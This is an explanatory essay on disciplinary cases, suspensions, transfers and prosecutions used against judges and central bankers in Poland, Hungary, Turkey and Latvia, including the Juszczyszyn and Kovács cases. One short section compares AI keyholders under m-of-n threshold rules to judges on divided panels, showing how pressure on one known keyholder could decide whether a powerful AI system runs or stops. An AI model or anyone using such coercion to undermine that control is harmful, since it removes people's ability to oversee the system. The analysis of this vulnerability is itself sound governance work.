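# Disciplinary proceedings, prosecution and intimidation of individual independent officeholders

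## Independent offices and the people who hold them

An independent officeholder is a person in a public post whose decisions the government may not direct. Judges are the oldest example, and others include central bankers and election commissioners. A government that wants a different ruling, interest rate or election count can rewrite the law on the institution, or it can target the officeholders with disciplinary proceedings, criminal charges, financial investigations or public attacks. Much of the recent European evidence on the targeting of officeholders comes from Poland, Hungary and Turkey. Governments could one day use the same method against people who control access to powerful AI systems.

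### Why some offices are independent

The state is often a party in its own courts. It prosecutes people, taxes them and expropriates their property, and they sue it. A judge who could lose their job by ruling against the state would give these people little protection. The *Report on the Independence of the Judicial System* (2010), from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, justifies independence on this basis. It says that independence exists so that judges can guard other people's rights, and "is not a personal privilege of the judges". The report also distinguishes between external independence, which is from ministers and parliaments, and internal independence, which is from senior judges. The two are connected, because a court president who can move a judge to other work can put pressure on that judge on a minister's behalf.

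Central banks are kept independent because cheap credit is popular before an election and the inflation comes later. EU law therefore forbids central bankers to seek or take instructions from anyone. Juliane Kokott, an adviser to the EU's top court, described independence as the "inviolable core" of a governor's office, as quoted in the Polish Press Agency's *CJEU case law*. Election commissions need independence for a simpler reason, which is that the people in power are competing in the elections.

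### The usual guarantees

Tenure is the right to stay in post until a fixed date or a retirement age, unless there are serious, provable grounds for removal. The United Nations (2022) text of the 1985 Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary requires it for both elected and appointed judges. The statute of the European Central Bank (ECB) allows the governor of an EU national central bank to be dismissed only if the governor no longer meets the conditions for the job or has committed serious misconduct. Poland's written guarantee is stricter than most. Under *The Constitution of the Republic of Poland* (1997), only a court judgment can remove, suspend or transfer a judge against his or her will. However, when parliament reorganises the courts, the state may move judges elsewhere or retire them on full pay.

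Officials can also pressure judges less openly, by withholding discretionary bonuses or benefits such as apartments. Protected pay prevents this. The Venice Commission wants the law to fix judges' salaries by general standards, and wants states to phase out discretionary bonuses and benefits.

An independent judiciary needs discipline as much as any other profession does. European countries commonly assign it to a judicial council or a disciplinary court, with a right of appeal to a court. Buquicchio and Dürr write in *Volkov vs. Ukraine and the Venice Commission's Approach* that councils made up only of judges "tended to be lenient", which is why the commission prefers a mixed council in which judges are a substantial part or a majority. Governments that have taken discipline out of judges' hands have cited this real weakness to justify doing so.

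The grounds for punishing a judge matter as much as who imposes the punishment. In *Independence of judges and lawyers*, García-Sayán (2020), then the UN's special rapporteur on judicial independence, reports a settled international rule that nobody may discipline a judge for the content of a ruling. Mistakes go to appeal, unless the judge acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. He also warns against vague offences, such as one in Poland under which a retired judge could face proceedings "for offending judicial dignity".

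### Two kinds of immunity

Functional immunity protects officeholders from liability for what they decide or say in office, and it continues after they leave. The Council of Europe's *Amicus Curiae Brief on the criminal liability of constitutional court judges* (2019) records a ruling by Moldova's Constitutional Court that its judges cannot be held liable for their votes and opinions, even after their terms end. The immunity does not cover bribery, because taking bribes is not part of a judge's job. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-3/20* (2021) that national central bank governors have immunity for their official acts as members of ECB bodies, and that fraud, corruption and money laundering can never be such acts. It added that an abusive prosecution meant to put pressure on a governor breaches EU law even where no immunity applies.

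Procedural immunity is wider and more temporary. It is a bar on arresting or charging an officeholder for any offence, private ones included, until a named body gives permission. Suppose a Polish prosecutor suspects a judge of drunk driving on a Sunday afternoon. The prosecutor must first ask a disciplinary court. The caught-in-the-act exception lets police hold a judge whom they find committing an offence, if the case requires it; the Polish Ministry of Justice's *Judicial immunity* gives checking identity and testing sobriety as examples. Even then the president of the local court can order the judge's immediate release. (Legal texts often call the two kinds "non-liability" and "inviolability". The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Suspension of the Second Paragraph of Article 83* of the Turkish constitution uses those words for members of parliament.)

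Lawyers disagree about whether judges should have procedural immunity. The Venice Commission's 2010 report supports only functional immunity, on the ground that judges who commit ordinary crimes should answer for them like anyone else. The Polish Constitutional Tribunal's *Procedure for Derogation of Judicial Immunity* (2007) defends procedural immunity, reasoning that mature democracies may manage without it but that it matters a great deal where the separation of powers is still young. The tribunal also reasoned that even a prosecutor's request to lift immunity lowers a judge's standing, and that a later refusal does not fully repair the damage. It therefore struck down a rule that gave disciplinary courts 24 hours to decide on urgent requests, and another that let prosecutors withhold the file from the judge without court review.

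By the Polish tribunal's own reasoning, it matters a good deal who grants the permission. Procedural immunity protects officeholders roughly to the extent that the body that can lift it is independent. García-Sayán found that a judicial council or similar independent body has a say in some countries, including Sweden and Georgia. In others, including Hungary and Latvia, the head of state or the national assembly decides.

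### Why press a person and leave the institution alone

A single official can open an investigation into an officeholder under disciplinary, criminal or tax codes that are already in force, without anyone having to vote on it. Changing the institution itself takes a bill, a majority and a public argument. In Hungary, where many rules on state bodies need a two-thirds vote, such a change can require the support of 133 of the 199 members of parliament.

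Pressure on a person can also pass for ordinary law enforcement or good management. García-Sayán calls the informal kind "disguised sanctions", which he defines as measures that harm a judge's professional life and whose real aim is to intimidate or interfere. The harm is easy to show, but the aim is hard to prove because superiors usually present an unwanted transfer as a way to make the court more efficient, and the withdrawal of a police escort as a budget cut, and these explanations are sometimes true.

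Latvia shows how hard it can be to tell legitimate proceedings from intimidation. In February 2018 its anti-corruption office barred the central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties, and that June prosecutors charged him with taking two bribes connected with the supervision of a commercial bank. A year after the ban, the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled it in *Judgment in Joined Cases C-202/18 Ilmārs Rimšēvičs v Latvia* (2019) because Latvia had produced no evidence of serious misconduct. The 2021 ruling on immunity still allowed for a bribery trial. Neither judgment decided whether he was guilty, so the suspicion behind the unlawful ban may still have been sound.

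The suspension in the Latvian case also left Latvia without a vote at ECB policy meetings, according to Reuters' *Latvia violated EU law in removing ECB policymaker, court rules*. A government with worse motives could seek this effect deliberately, because a change in one or two members can alter the decisions of a body that votes by majority. If a nine-member court divides five to four, one judge who switches sides reverses the result. Suspending one judge from the majority leaves a tie, and suspending two turns the majority into a minority. One switch also reverses a two-to-one decision on a three-judge panel, and many cases go before a single judge.

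Governments can combine changes to the law with cases against individual officeholders. Poland's government first changed the law on who disciplines judges, and the new bodies then took up cases against particular judges. Similar concerns have arisen elsewhere in Europe. The Council of Europe's advisory council of judges adopted an opinion on disciplinary liability in December 2024. As background, Wahl (2024), in *CCJE Opinion on the Disciplinary Liability of Judges*, explains that European courts had found in several cases that executives used discipline to silence or remove judges who did not decide in their favour.

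The pressures García-Sayán lists range from being given a smaller office to being arrested. With financial investigations added, they fall into six groups according to the means used. The timings are approximate and vary by country.

| Pressure | Who applies it | What the target loses | How fast it bites | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary case | Disciplinary officer, court president or judicial council | Time and reputation; later perhaps pay or the post | On opening; a verdict may take years | Disciplinary court, then an appeal court |
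| Suspension | Disciplinary body or court; sometimes an investigating agency | Cases, vote, often part of the salary | The same day | The body that ordered it, or a higher court |
| Transfer or worse conditions | Court president, council or ministry | Familiar work, staff, a settled home life | Days to weeks | A court, where the law allows review |
| Criminal charge | Prosecutor, once any immunity is out of the way | Reputation at once; liberty on arrest | Hours for an arrest, years for a trial | The body that guards immunity; the criminal courts |
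| Tax, asset or financial investigation | Tax office, auditors or prosecutor | Privacy, legal fees, use of frozen assets | Weeks to months | Tax, administrative or criminal courts |
| Smear campaign | Politicians, friendly media, anonymous accounts | Good name and sense of safety | The same day | Nobody fully; a civil court may order a correction |

Disciplinary proceedings, prosecution and intimidation often occur together. García-Sayán uses the term "judicial harassment" for disciplinary cases, civil suits and prosecutions that officials pursue at the same time to make a judge drop a case, change courts or resign. Some stay open for years because an open case keeps pressure on the judge. He found that judges handling corruption, organised crime and human rights cases were especially exposed, and several judges' associations told him that their own leaders had become targets.

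### Poland, Hungary and Turkey: who governed and who disciplined judges

| Country and period | Who governed | Who disciplined judges |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2015 to 2023 | Law and Justice, from November 2015 | Until 2018, disciplinary courts whose members the judges chose, under the Supreme Court. From 2018, disciplinary officers and first-instance disciplinary judges whom the justice minister chose, with the Disciplinary Chamber above them. From 2022, the Chamber of Professional Liability in its place |
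| Poland, since December 2023 | A coalition under Donald Tusk, alongside presidents from the opposing camp | The new government inherited the Chamber of Professional Liability |
| Hungary, 2010 to April 2026 | Fidesz, under Viktor Orbán | Service courts made up of judges; from 2012 the National Judicial Council, the judges' elected body, appointed their members |
| Hungary, since the April 2026 election | Tisza, the party of Péter Magyar, holds the majority in parliament | The new majority inherited the service courts |
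| Turkey, 2013 to 2017 | The Justice and Development Party (AKP), under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, prime minister and from 2014 president | The HSYK, a council of 22; judges and prosecutors in the lower courts elected ten |
| Turkey, since 2017 | Erdoğan, from 2018 with full executive powers | The HSK, a council of 13; the president picks four and parliament seven, and the justice minister and a deputy hold the other seats |

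The Polish change relied on a gap in the constitution. Article 187 reserves for judges 15 of the 25 seats on the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges, but it leaves ordinary statute to determine how those 15 are chosen. Judges used to choose them, until a law of December 2017 gave the choice to the lower house of parliament. Parliament already filled six other seats, so it now filled 21 of the 25. The new council then nominated the judges of the Disciplinary Chamber. Law and Justice defended its changes as a way to make a closed judicial caste answerable to voters. Its critics pointed out that the justice minister, who had also been prosecutor general since 2016, now had influence over both the charging and the judging of judges.

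In Hungary the argument was more about court administration than disciplinary courts. Fidesz put a single official, elected by parliament, in charge of running the courts and promised faster justice. Critics objected that one person now had too much influence over judges' careers. The Turkish government justified its actions by saying that followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen had infiltrated the courts and the police. It pressed this charge much harder after the attempted coup of July 2016 and the arrests of judges that followed. Its opponents saw its actions as a takeover of the council that could end any judge's career.

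Changes of government have not ended the pressure on officeholders, and they have made it harder to judge. In October 2023, days after the election that ended Law and Justice's majority, Tusk said his side had the votes to put the central bank governor, Adam Glapiński, before the State Tribunal, the court that tries high officials. Tusk presented this as holding powerful people to account. The outgoing prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, called it "the biggest attack on central bank independence", PAP reported.

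Hungary followed a similar course in 2026. Tisza won 138 seats on 12 April, enough to amend the constitution. Magyar then demanded the resignations of the president, the head of the Kúria (the supreme court), the prosecutor general and the Constitutional Court judges he linked to Fidesz, and threatened to start removal proceedings if they stayed (Pieńkowski, 2026, *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*). Tisza argued that Fidesz had captured these offices. Even if its aim was justified, its method was to pressure named individuals who had time left to serve.

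### AI keyholders and threshold rules

An AI keyholder is a person whose approval or cryptographic key is needed to run, change or stop a powerful AI system or the computers it uses. A threshold rule, or m-of-n rule, requires approval from at least m of n keyholders before an action can go ahead. Under a three-of-five rule, any three keyholders can authorise the action, and any three can block it by refusing, since only two would remain. Someone who wants the action and already has two willing keyholders needs one more. If the public knows who the five are, that third keyholder's position resembles a judge's on a divided panel. Each is a known person whose consent counts towards a fixed number, and each can settle the result by changing their mind, without any change to the rule.

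## Discipline, suspension and transfer

Between 2018 and 2022, Poland's justice minister could influence almost every stage of a disciplinary case against a judge and could keep a case open after an investigator wanted to close it. In Hungary and Turkey, the people who ran the courts relied more on reassigning judges, which required no proof of misconduct.

### How a Polish case began

In 2018 Zbigniew Ziobro, then the justice minister, appointed Piotr Schab as chief disciplinary officer and Przemysław Radzik and Michał Lasota as his deputies. Local officers worked under them at the regional and appeal courts. For each local post, an assembly of judges initially put forward the six candidates with the most votes, and the chief officer picked from among them, according to the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights' *Disciplinary proceedings against judges and prosecutors* (2022). The Muzzle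 Act of 2020 ended the judges' role in the selection. The last officers chosen under the old rules left in 2022. They had not opened cases to frighten judges, according to *How independent judges are harassed in PiS's and Ziobro's Poland*, an analysis by the Osiatyński Archive on ruleoflaw.pl.

A case started with a preliminary inquiry, in which the officer could demand an explanation from the judge or question colleagues as witnesses. Formal charges came next, and then a hearing before a disciplinary court. The chief officer could take a case away from a local officer who saw nothing wrong. This happened in the case of Monika Frąckowiak, a judge in Poznań who had criticised the government's court changes at demonstrations. According to ruleoflaw.pl's *Judges under fire*, the regional officer found no misconduct, but the chief officer took over and added a complaint about her part in a mock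 trial for young people at a music festival. He later dropped that complaint, reviewed her work in court and charged her with finishing written judgments late. Another local officer, Mariola Głowacka, refused to charge a judge who had acquitted the wife of Poznań's mayor of swearing at a demonstration. The chief officer then opened proceedings against Głowacka.

The minister could also appoint a special officer for a single case, which excluded every other officer from it. If the allegation was an intentional crime, that officer could be a prosecutor. When an officer refused to open a case or decided to close one, the minister could object. The objection bound the officer, and the law set no limit on how often the minister could object in the same case (Gajda-Roszczynialska and Markiewicz 2020, *Disciplinary Proceedings as an Instrument for Breaking the Rule of Law*). Since the limitation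 period stopped running while proceedings were open, a judge could in theory remain under accusation indefinitely. Markiewicz was not a neutral observer, since he led the judges' association Iustitia and the officers had charged him too. But in an October 2019 announcement carried by Wired-Gov, the European Commission made the same complaint that the new rules let the minister keep charges pending against judges through officers he had appointed.

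### Who sat in the Disciplinary Chamber

Disciplinary courts attached to the courts of appeal heard ordinary cases first, in panels of three. The minister set the number of judges in these courts and appointed them. The president of the Disciplinary Chamber chose which court would hear each case. The European Commission challenged this power in a case reproduced by Consulta Online. The Chamber heard appeals, and it also heard a case from the beginning if the alleged offence amounted to an intentional crime. An officer could therefore bring a judge straight before the Chamber by describing the conduct as criminal.

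Formally, the Chamber's judges joined the Supreme Court in the usual way. The National Council of the Judiciary, now filled mainly by parliament, nominated them, and the president of Poland appointed them. Half of the judges were former prosecutors, according to Gajda-Roszczynialska and Markiewicz. Two judges usually sat with a lay member elected by the Senate, the upper house of parliament. The Chamber had its own budget, and its president ranked almost as high as the head of the Supreme Court.

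The Supreme Court's labour chamber ruled on 5 December 2019 that the Disciplinary Chamber, also part of the Supreme Court, was not a court under EU or Polish law. It relied on a combination of features, none decisive alone: the Disciplinary Chamber had been built from scratch, staffed only with newcomers who had strong ties to the government and parliament and were chosen by a council that was not independent, and given powers taken from other courts. In January 2020, 59 judges from three of the Supreme Court's chambers reached the same conclusion about the Disciplinary Chamber's rulings.

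### Offences before and after the Muzzle Act

Until February 2020 the law punished judges for "professional misconduct" and gave two examples: obvious and gross violations of the law, and conduct that compromised the dignity of their office. These phrases are vague, but the Supreme Court had for years read them narrowly, treating ordinary legal mistakes as a matter for appeal rather than discipline.

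The narrow reading protected judges only while the court that applied it stayed independent. The Court of Justice of the EU relied on this point in July 2021, when it upheld every complaint the Commission had made and held that Poland's disciplinary rules broke EU law (*Disciplinary regime for judges in Poland is not compatible with EU law*, 2021). The Court accepted the usual exceptions to judges' protection from discipline, which cover bad faith and gross negligence. It objected to Poland's wording because the wording did not limit punishment to such cases, and because a new chamber that was not independent now interpreted it.

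The ruling party's members of parliament introduced the Muzzle Act on 12 December 2019. The lower house passed it eight days later, overrode the Senate's rejection in January, and the act came into force on 14 February 2020. It kept the two old grounds and added three:

- acts or omissions that could prevent or seriously obstruct the work of the courts
- actions that question whether someone is a judge, whether their appointment is effective, or the authority of a constitutional body
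- public activity incompatible with the independence of courts and judges

A separate clause forbade courts to assess whether a judge had been lawfully appointed. The usual penalty for the new offences was removal from the profession or transfer to another court. The act also required judges to disclose their membership of judges' associations for publication online.

Under these provisions, judges risked dismissal for applying a ruling of the Court of Justice of the EU to a colleague's appointment, but ignoring the ruling would breach EU law. The ruling, issued on 19 November 2019, required Polish courts to check whether the Disciplinary Chamber was independent, partly by looking at who had nominated its members. The Muzzle Act had been in force for more than three years when the EU court found it incompatible with EU law on 5 June 2023, as Agence Europe's *Polish law on independence and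 private life of judges infringes EU law* reported.

### Penalties before a verdict

Under Polish law, a judge could be suspended and lose pay before any finding of guilt. A court president or the minister could remove a judge from all cases for up to a month if "the solemnity of the court" or important interests of the service required it. A disciplinary court then decided whether to suspend the judge for longer. If it did, it had to cut the judge's salary by 25% to 50%. The suspension had no fixed end and normally lasted until the disciplinary case finished. The judge could appeal, but the suspension stayed in force in the meantime. A judge who was acquitted, or whose case was discontinued, got the missing pay back.

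Appeals against a first ruling by the Disciplinary Chamber went to another panel of the same Chamber. The Chamber could also lift a judge's immunity from prosecution and suspend the judge at the same time, as it did with the Warsaw judge Igor Tuleya. The European Court of Human Rights describes his case in *Tuleya v. Poland*.

### The case of Paweł Juszczyszyn

Paweł Juszczyszyn had been a district court judge in Olsztyn, in northern Poland, since 2003. In September 2019 the minister seconded him to the regional court, where he heard civil appeals. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Juszczyszyn v. Poland* (2022) describes in detail what happened next.

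On 20 November 2019, the day after the EU court's ruling on judicial independence, Juszczyszyn was hearing an appeal in a dispute over money between an investment fund and an individual. The judge who had decided the case in the lower court owed their appointment to the new National Council of the Judiciary. Juszczyszyn ordered the head of the lower house's chancellery to hand over, within a week, the lists of people who had supported the candidates for the council. The lists mattered because a candidate without enough valid signatures could not lawfully have stood. They were still secret, although Poland's top administrative court had ordered their release that June.

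On 25 November the minister ended Juszczyszyn's secondment without giving reasons, and the next day he told a press conference that such conduct meant the "anarchisation of the Polish judiciary". Juszczyszyn told reporters that a judge must not be afraid of politicians. On 28 November Lasota, the deputy disciplinary officer, charged him with four offences: one for the order, one for speaking to the press, and two for requests to withdraw from a criminal case. Lasota also described the order as the crime of abuse of power, which sent the case directly to the Disciplinary Chamber. On 29 November, nine days after the order, the president of the district court, Maciej Nawacki, barred Juszczyszyn from hearing cases for a month. Nawacki sat on the new council, so one of the lists Juszczyszyn had asked for concerned Nawacki's candidacy.

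On 23 December the Disciplinary Chamber's first panel lifted Nawacki's ban. The panel thought the order plainly unjustified, but held that issuing an unfounded decision did not compromise the dignity of a judge's office, and it saw no evidence of a crime. Lasota appealed and asked for a 50% pay cut. On 4 February 2020 a second panel suspended Juszczyszyn indefinitely and cut his pay by 40%. It said that the order had no stated legal basis, was unrelated to the dispute and delayed the parties' case. It added that questioning another judge's appointment amounted to an accusation against the president of Poland, who appoints judges. The president signed the Muzzle Act the same day, but the Chamber had suspended Juszczyszyn by stretching the existing offences, without needing the new ones.

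Five months later Lasota brought another charge, over a speeding offence from October 2015.

Juszczyszyn refused to take part in the Chamber's hearings because he did not accept that it was a court. He went to the civil courts instead. In April 2021 a court in Bydgoszcz ordered his employer to let him work while his lawsuit continued. He also applied to all 46 regional courts in the country to suspend the effect of the Chamber's decision, and in May the Olsztyn court did so. Neither order got him back to work. On 17 December 2021 the Bydgoszcz court ruled in his favour on the main claim. Nawacki's term as court president had just run out, and on 20 December the vice-president reinstated Juszczyszyn. The minister reappointed Nawacki the same day, and Nawacki immediately cancelled the reinstatement.

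A single judge of the Disciplinary Chamber, who had sat on the first panel in 2019, lifted the suspension on his own initiative on 23 May 2022. He reasoned that such a long suspension made sense only if the suspended judge faced a real risk of removal, and that Juszczyszyn did not. The suspension had lasted two years, three months and 18 days. Nawacki then put Juszczyszyn on compulsory leave until July, to use up old holiday, and moved him against his will from the civil division to the family division. The disciplinary case, which had passed to the new Chamber of Professional Liability, was still open when the European Court of Human Rights considered Juszczyszyn's complaint in September 2022.

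### What the European Court of Human Rights found

The court ruled on 6 October 2022 that Poland had violated three articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. It found a violation of Article 6, the right to a fair hearing, because the Disciplinary Chamber was not a "tribunal established by law", as a council without sufficient independence had nominated its judges. It found a violation of Article 8, which protects private life and with it a person's professional reputation, because the suspension had no proper legal basis. The Polish constitution allows only a court to suspend a judge, and the Chamber was not one. Juszczyszyn also could not have foreseen that an order for documents would count as a gross violation of the law. The court found it striking that the second panel had cited none of the earlier Polish case law on that phrase.

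The third finding concerned motive. Article 18 forbids a state to restrict rights for purposes other than those the Convention permits. Breaking another article does not prove a breach of Article 18. If the state had both proper and improper aims, the improper one must have been the main one. The court must be satisfied of this beyond reasonable doubt, although it may infer it from the circumstances.

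The judges were willing to assume that Poland had also been protecting the rights of the parties to the lawsuit, but they concluded that its main purpose was to punish Juszczyszyn and deter him from checking the status of judges whom the new council had nominated. They based this on the sequence of events. The minister, or people he had appointed as disciplinary officer or court president, took all the early measures. The Disciplinary Chamber disregarded major rulings from the EU court and Poland's own Supreme Court that supported what Juszczyszyn had done. Parliament was writing the same prohibition into the Muzzle Act while his case was under way.

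Two of the seven judges disagreed with part of this. They accepted that Poland had violated Article 6, since Juszczyszyn could not challenge his suspension before a proper court. But they thought he had not shown effects on his private life serious enough for Article 8 to apply, so in their view the question of motive under Article 18 could not arise.

The court awarded him €30,000. It refused his separate claim for about €23,000 in lost salary, partly on the ground that he had not earned the money while suspended.

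### The government's defence

Law and Justice argued that judges had protected their own for years, so discipline needed people from outside the profession. The general concern was reasonable, since Buquicchio and Dürr describe leniency in councils made up only of judges. Lay members and a separate disciplinary chamber are both plausible remedies.

Before the European Court of Human Rights, the government also argued that neither the disciplinary officers nor the Chamber's judges were subordinate to the minister, and that only independent judges could review their decisions. It said that all judges had to meet the highest standards and that investigating one of them served public trust. It argued that the suspension was temporary, that Juszczyszyn remained a judge, and that paying him in full while he was not working would have wasted public money. It called his claim about hidden motives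 an assumption without proof.

The reasons the Chamber gave in February 2020 also deserve some weight. It said that judges should decide the dispute in front of them, that neither party had raised the other judge's status, and that the public would lose confidence if judges could not agree on who was a judge. The danger of confusion was real, because courts that reject each other's judges can leave people unsure whether their divorce or inheritance is valid. The first panel's ruling in Juszczyszyn's favour is also some evidence that the Chamber's members did not simply follow instructions.

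Still, the need for outsiders does not explain why the minister should choose the investigators or be able to stop them from closing a case, or why the outsiders owed their places to politicians. The argument about judges protecting each other concerns corruption, idleness and bad behaviour, whereas Juszczyszyn's main offence was a procedural order that a higher court could have corrected. The choice of targets also raises doubts. *Judges under fire* pointed out that most Polish judges could face charges for late written judgments because of their workload, and that Radzik, the deputy disciplinary officer, had been late with his own.

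Law and Justice politicians later abandoned the Chamber without accepting the legal criticism. Marek Ast, who chaired the parliamentary justice committee, responded to the EU court's 2021 ruling by saying that only member states may organise their courts (Irish Legal News, *Poland's disciplinary rules for judges break EU law*). Jarosław Kaczyński, the party's leader, denied that EU rulings were the reason and said the Chamber would go because it had "failed to live up to expectations" (quoted in Mazur, 2022, *Challenging the principles of primacy and direct applicability of EU law*, a report for the judges' association Themis).

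### How many judges were targeted

The published figures for Poland differ widely because the people who compiled them counted different things. *Judges under fire* is a journalist's list of names for 2018 and 2019, and it mixes judges who had only answered questions with judges who faced charges. It also includes Łukasz Biliński, who faced no disciplinary case. He had acquitted street protesters in Warsaw. The ministry abolished the department where he worked, and his court's president moved him to family cases.

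The report *Justice under Pressure*, by judges from Iustitia and a prosecutor from the association Lex Super Omnia (2020), used source documents to list judges against whom Schab and his deputies had opened investigations or disciplinary proceedings. Gajda-Roszczynialska and Markiewicz distinguished formal charges from informal pressure.

| Date | Source | Judges | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
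| End of 2018 | ruleoflaw.pl, *Judges under fire* | 11 | Known cases of pressure, of any kind |
| End of 2019 | ruleoflaw.pl, *Judges under fire* | 43 | Questioning, preliminary inquiries and formal charges, including some dropped cases |
| September 2020 | Gajda-Roszczynialska and Markiewicz | 34 | Formal disciplinary charges |
| September 2020 | Gajda-Roszczynialska and Markiewicz | 26 | Informal pressure, such as changed duties, moves, threats of charges and public harassment |
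| November 2020 | Evidence to a Council of Europe parliamentary committee | 22 | Disciplinary proceedings over questions to the EU court or challenges to the new council and its nominees |
| February 2022 | Mazur | 21 | Judges pursued after the EU court's November 2019 ruling, mostly in 2020 |
| 2022 or later | ruleoflaw.pl, Osiatyński Archive analysis | 100 to 200 | An estimate of harassment of all kinds |

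These rows overlap, so adding them up would count many judges several times. Nearly all the figures come from judges' associations or sympathetic journalists. These sources had good access to the targets and an interest in showing a broad campaign. The figure of 34 formal charges is probably the most useful, since formal charges are documented. Poland has roughly 10,000 judges, so this was about one in 300.

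None of the counts gives a total for final penalties. Individual cases suggest that punishment over the content of a ruling was much rarer than charges. *Judges under fire* names Alina Czubieniak as the first judge whom the Disciplinary Chamber punished for a ruling, in a case about a boy with an intellectual disability who could not read or write. The ministry said she had released a dangerous paedophile, while her supporters said she had applied human rights standards. In another case, Dominik Czeszkiewicz, a judge in Suwałki, faced charges about his handling of other cases after he acquitted activists who had disrupted a campaign rally. The local officer withdrew the charges in 2018.

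### Hungary: András Kovács and the Kúria adviser

A court president can reduce a judge's influence without any disciplinary verdict, as happened at Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria. The fullest account comes from the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group that helped the judge sue. The group took his side, but the main facts come from court rulings and the Kúria president's own documents.

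András Kovács had been a head of panel at the Kúria since 2012. A panel there is a pool of five to seven judges whose head organises the work and presides over hearings. Kovács was one of two heads of Administrative Panel II, which had ruled against the government in sensitive cases. In 2021 the panel stopped a government referendum question on LGBTQ issues from going to a vote. In 2022 it found that the government had broken the law by sending mass pre-election emails to addresses collected for another purpose.

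Parliament had elected András Zs. Varga president of the Kúria over the objection of the National Judicial Council. In October 2023 he proposed a new scheme for allocating cases that dissolved Panel II and moved its judges to other panels. The Kúria's administrative judges voted on the scheme openly because the leadership did not treat it as a decision about individuals, so any judge who opposed the president had to do so in public. The scheme took effect on 1 January 2024. Courts do sometimes need to reorganise, but one academic article described the change as retaliation.

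Kovács wrote a case study of how the scheme had come about and sent it to Varga for comment. On 7 May 2024 Varga forbade him to publish it, saying that it used non-public data and would damage the authority of the courts. Kovács had also co-written a study on judges' freedom of expression, and the Hungarian Academy of Sciences arranged a public debate about it for 2 p.m. on 27 June. On 26 June the Kúria summoned him to a hearing at the same time as the debate. The hearing was part of an "integrity procedure", an internal check on conduct. He asked for another date, the Kúria refused, and he attended the debate online.

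The integrity procedure ended in July with a finding that Kovács had acted wrongly by telling the parties in a referendum case that the new scheme might not have assigned their case to the right judges, and by sending his studies to a journal's editors. In September Varga reprimanded him in writing for missing the hearing and joining the debate without permission. Varga also ordered a special assessment of whether Kovács was fit to lead a panel, though he had passed a regular one about 18 months earlier. The assessors found no specific fault in how he ran his panel, but objected that his criticism caused tension inside the court and weakened trust in it outside.

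On 26 November 2024 Varga suspended Kovács's powers as head of panel for two years. Kovács kept his title and full pay but could no longer preside over hearings or organise the panel's work. The main reason Varga gave in the minutes was that Kovács interpreted the allocation scheme differently from the court's leaders and applied his interpretation in cases. Varga thus in effect admitted in writing that the measure was a response to how a judge had decided a legal question.

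Hungary's lower courts ruled against Varga, the president of the Kúria, the country's highest court. A service court quashed the reprimand in February 2025. Varga appealed, then withdrew the reprimand just before the appeal ruling, which ended the case. In March a Budapest labour court declared the suspension void, because the law allows a head of panel to be removed only for unsuitability or as a disciplinary penalty, and neither applied. The Budapest appeal court upheld that decision in a final judgment on 17 June. It also struck out a passage in the first ruling that would have let a Kúria president limit a panel head's tasks for administrative reasons. Varga or a successor could have relied on that passage to try the same measure again.

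Kovács returned to his role. In August 2025 Varga asked the Kúria, the court he led, for an extraordinary review, and the request was still pending in October.

Varga also dismissed a part-time senior scientific adviser, whom the Helsinki Committee does not name. Advisers help the Kúria's judges prepare cases but lack a judge's protection against removal. She had co-written an academic study on Hungary's courts, and in September 2024 its authors discussed the manuscript at a small workshop. Varga dismissed her the next month with immediate effect, citing passages, written by her co-author, about the "occupying" of the Kúria. Varga also held against her the result of an integrity procedure about a question she had asked at a conference in April. She learned only a day before her dismissal that this procedure had taken place.

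The Budapest regional court ruled on 18 June 2025 that the dismissal was disproportionate and therefore unlawful, and ordered the Kúria president to pay her missing salary. It accepted that protecting public trust in the courts could be a legitimate reason to dismiss someone. But she had acted in good faith on a matter of public interest, and only a few people had seen the manuscript. The ruling was not yet final in October 2025.

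### Turkey: transfer by decree

Turkish judges expect to move. Some judicial districts are more popular than others, and a rotation system makes judges serve in several of them so that remote courts have enough staff. The HSYK, the council that manages judges' careers, moves them by decree, which is essentially a list of names with each person's old and new post. It issues the main decree in summer and can issue others at any time.

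This routine lets a government with influence over the council move judges it dislikes. Article 139 of the Turkish constitution protects judges from dismissal and early retirement but does not guarantee them a particular court or city. Article 159 bars courts from reviewing the council's decisions, except dismissals from the profession. A judge can ask the council to reconsider an unwanted transfer but cannot challenge it in court.

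In January 2014, a few weeks after police in Istanbul detained the sons of several ministers in a corruption investigation, the HSYK transferred nearly a hundred judges and prosecutors in one decree. The government said it was dealing with Gülen's followers in the justice system. That explanation is hard to test because such a decree can combine ordinary rotations with removals from a particular case and does not have to give separate reasons for each. A transferred judge loses the case file immediately, and the judge's family may have to choose between moving and living apart.

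In March 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Bilgen v. Turkey* that Turkey had violated a judge's right of access to a court, because he could not seek review of the council's decision to move him from Ankara to a lower-ranked district against his will. The court later cited the case in its Juszczyszyn judgment. The Court of Justice of the EU took a similar view in a Polish case in October 2021, saying that moving a judge between divisions of the same court without consent or appeal could undermine independence.

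### Why these measures worked

Each measure took effect at once, and the target then had to spend months or years trying to get it reversed. In most of the Polish and Hungarian cases, the target eventually won.

| Measure | Took effect | What happened on review | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juszczyszyn's suspension and 40% pay cut | 4 February 2020 | The Disciplinary Chamber lifted both on 23 May 2022 | Over 2 years 3 months |
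| Ban on Kovács's case study | 7 May 2024 | Still under review in October 2025 | Over 17 months |
| Kovács's reprimand | 19 September 2024 | A service court quashed it on 21 February 2025; Varga withdrew it during his appeal | At least 5 months |
| The Kúria adviser's dismissal | October 2024 | A court found it unlawful on 18 June 2025, subject to appeal | At least 8 months |
| Suspension of Kovács as head of panel | 26 November 2024 | Final judgment in his favour on 17 June 2025 | Almost 7 months |

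Kovács and Juszczyszyn both won before ordinary courts, but Kovács recovered his role much faster, probably for reasons that had little to do with the strength of their cases. In Hungary the labour courts had clear authority over the dispute, and the Kúria carried out the final ruling even while Varga contested it. In Poland the Disciplinary Chamber insisted that it alone could decide on a suspension, and the court president, whose post depended on the minister, refused to act on the civil courts' orders. Juszczyszyn filed criminal complaints about the refusal, but prosecutors, whom the minister also headed, declined to investigate.

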